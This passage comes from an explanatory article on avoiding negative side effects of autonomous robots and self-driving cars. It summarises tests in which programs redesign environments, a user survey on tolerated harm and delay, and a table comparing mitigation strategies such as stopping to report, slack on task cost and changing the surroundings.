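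In the box-pushing tests, the designer could choose from 24 changes. After seeing at most five sample runs, it found a change that prevented all the harm without making the robot's task any harder, even where the robot could not have avoided the harm alone. In the driving tests, the changes included filling potholes and lowering speed limits. With a slack of 25%, the designer prevented all the harm after ten sample runs when it considered every change, but only reduced the harm when it considered four. These designers were computer programs with a correct model of the harm, so a person who misjudges the robot's route might do worse.

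People already change buildings to suit robots. Amazon covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare and turned its air conditioning units to blow sideways. In the room, the user could open door 2 before the robot starts. On the pavement, a low rail would prevent slides into the street. A marked bay beside a busy doorway would give the robot somewhere to replan without blocking anyone.

The user must have the right and the skill to make the change. A householder can move a rug but cannot put up a rail on a public pavement. Changes can also get in the way of other people and other robots, which the method does not account for.

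### How much harm and delay users accept

The slack and the tolerance for harm both depend on what users will put up with. Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein surveyed users about this, as Saisubramanian's slides describe. They recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and invited 300 to take surveys about a robot vacuum cleaner and a self-driving car. Each survey produced 183 valid responses. The vacuum cleaner sprayed water on the wall while it cleaned the floor. The car drove fast through potholes and braked harshly at stop signs.

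Most people would tolerate mild to moderate side effects but wanted the system to minimise them. They were generally willing to accept less efficient behaviour, such as a longer route, in exchange for fewer side effects, and more so for the car than for the vacuum cleaner. Saisubramanian's explanation for this is that human drivers also take detours to avoid bumpy roads. People were also willing to help by giving feedback, marking safe areas or rearranging their surroundings.

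These answers support giving the agent some slack, but they are weak evidence about how much. People who accept a longer route in a questionnaire may not accept it when it makes them late for work. Another limitation is that the survey asked about harm to the users themselves, such as a bumpy ride or a wet wall. Passengers may care much less about splashing a stranger, who has no say in how much slack the agent gets.

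### Choosing between the options

| Option | Severity of the harm | Reversibility | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and report | Any, if the agent can wait safely | Best when nobody could undo the harm | Reply before the task can continue |
| Put the task first, within a slack | Mild or significant, but not safety-critical | Easiest if someone can repair the damage, because the repair has a price | Give feedback and set the slack beforehand |
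| Limit the harm over whole runs | Harm that grows with repetition or depends on the order of events | A tolerance above zero suits only harm that someone can undo or accept | Label past runs and set the tolerance beforehand |
| Adjust the caution online | Frequent harm that is tolerable at a low rate | Unsuitable if one irreversible violation would be a disaster | Report violations, or provide a program that detects them |
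| Change the surroundings | Mild or significant in the tests, though a barrier can also prevent severe harm | Useful for irreversible harm because it acts in advance | Be on the site and be allowed to change it |

In the example of the robot in the room, a user who will be away and doesn't mind paying for carpet cleaning could set a slack in advance. If the carpet is an heirloom, the robot should leave the switch on and wait for a reply. A user who is at home can open the door.

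The hardest case is a severe harm that the agent cannot avoid by stopping, such as when a robot is already in the street and its only approved way out is blocked. It has no time to ask, and slack on its travel time does not help. The planner should then pick the least dangerous action available, even if that means entering a state the user has not approved. Someone has to decide this before the robot sets off, because the constraints in Zhang and colleagues' program would rule out every action.
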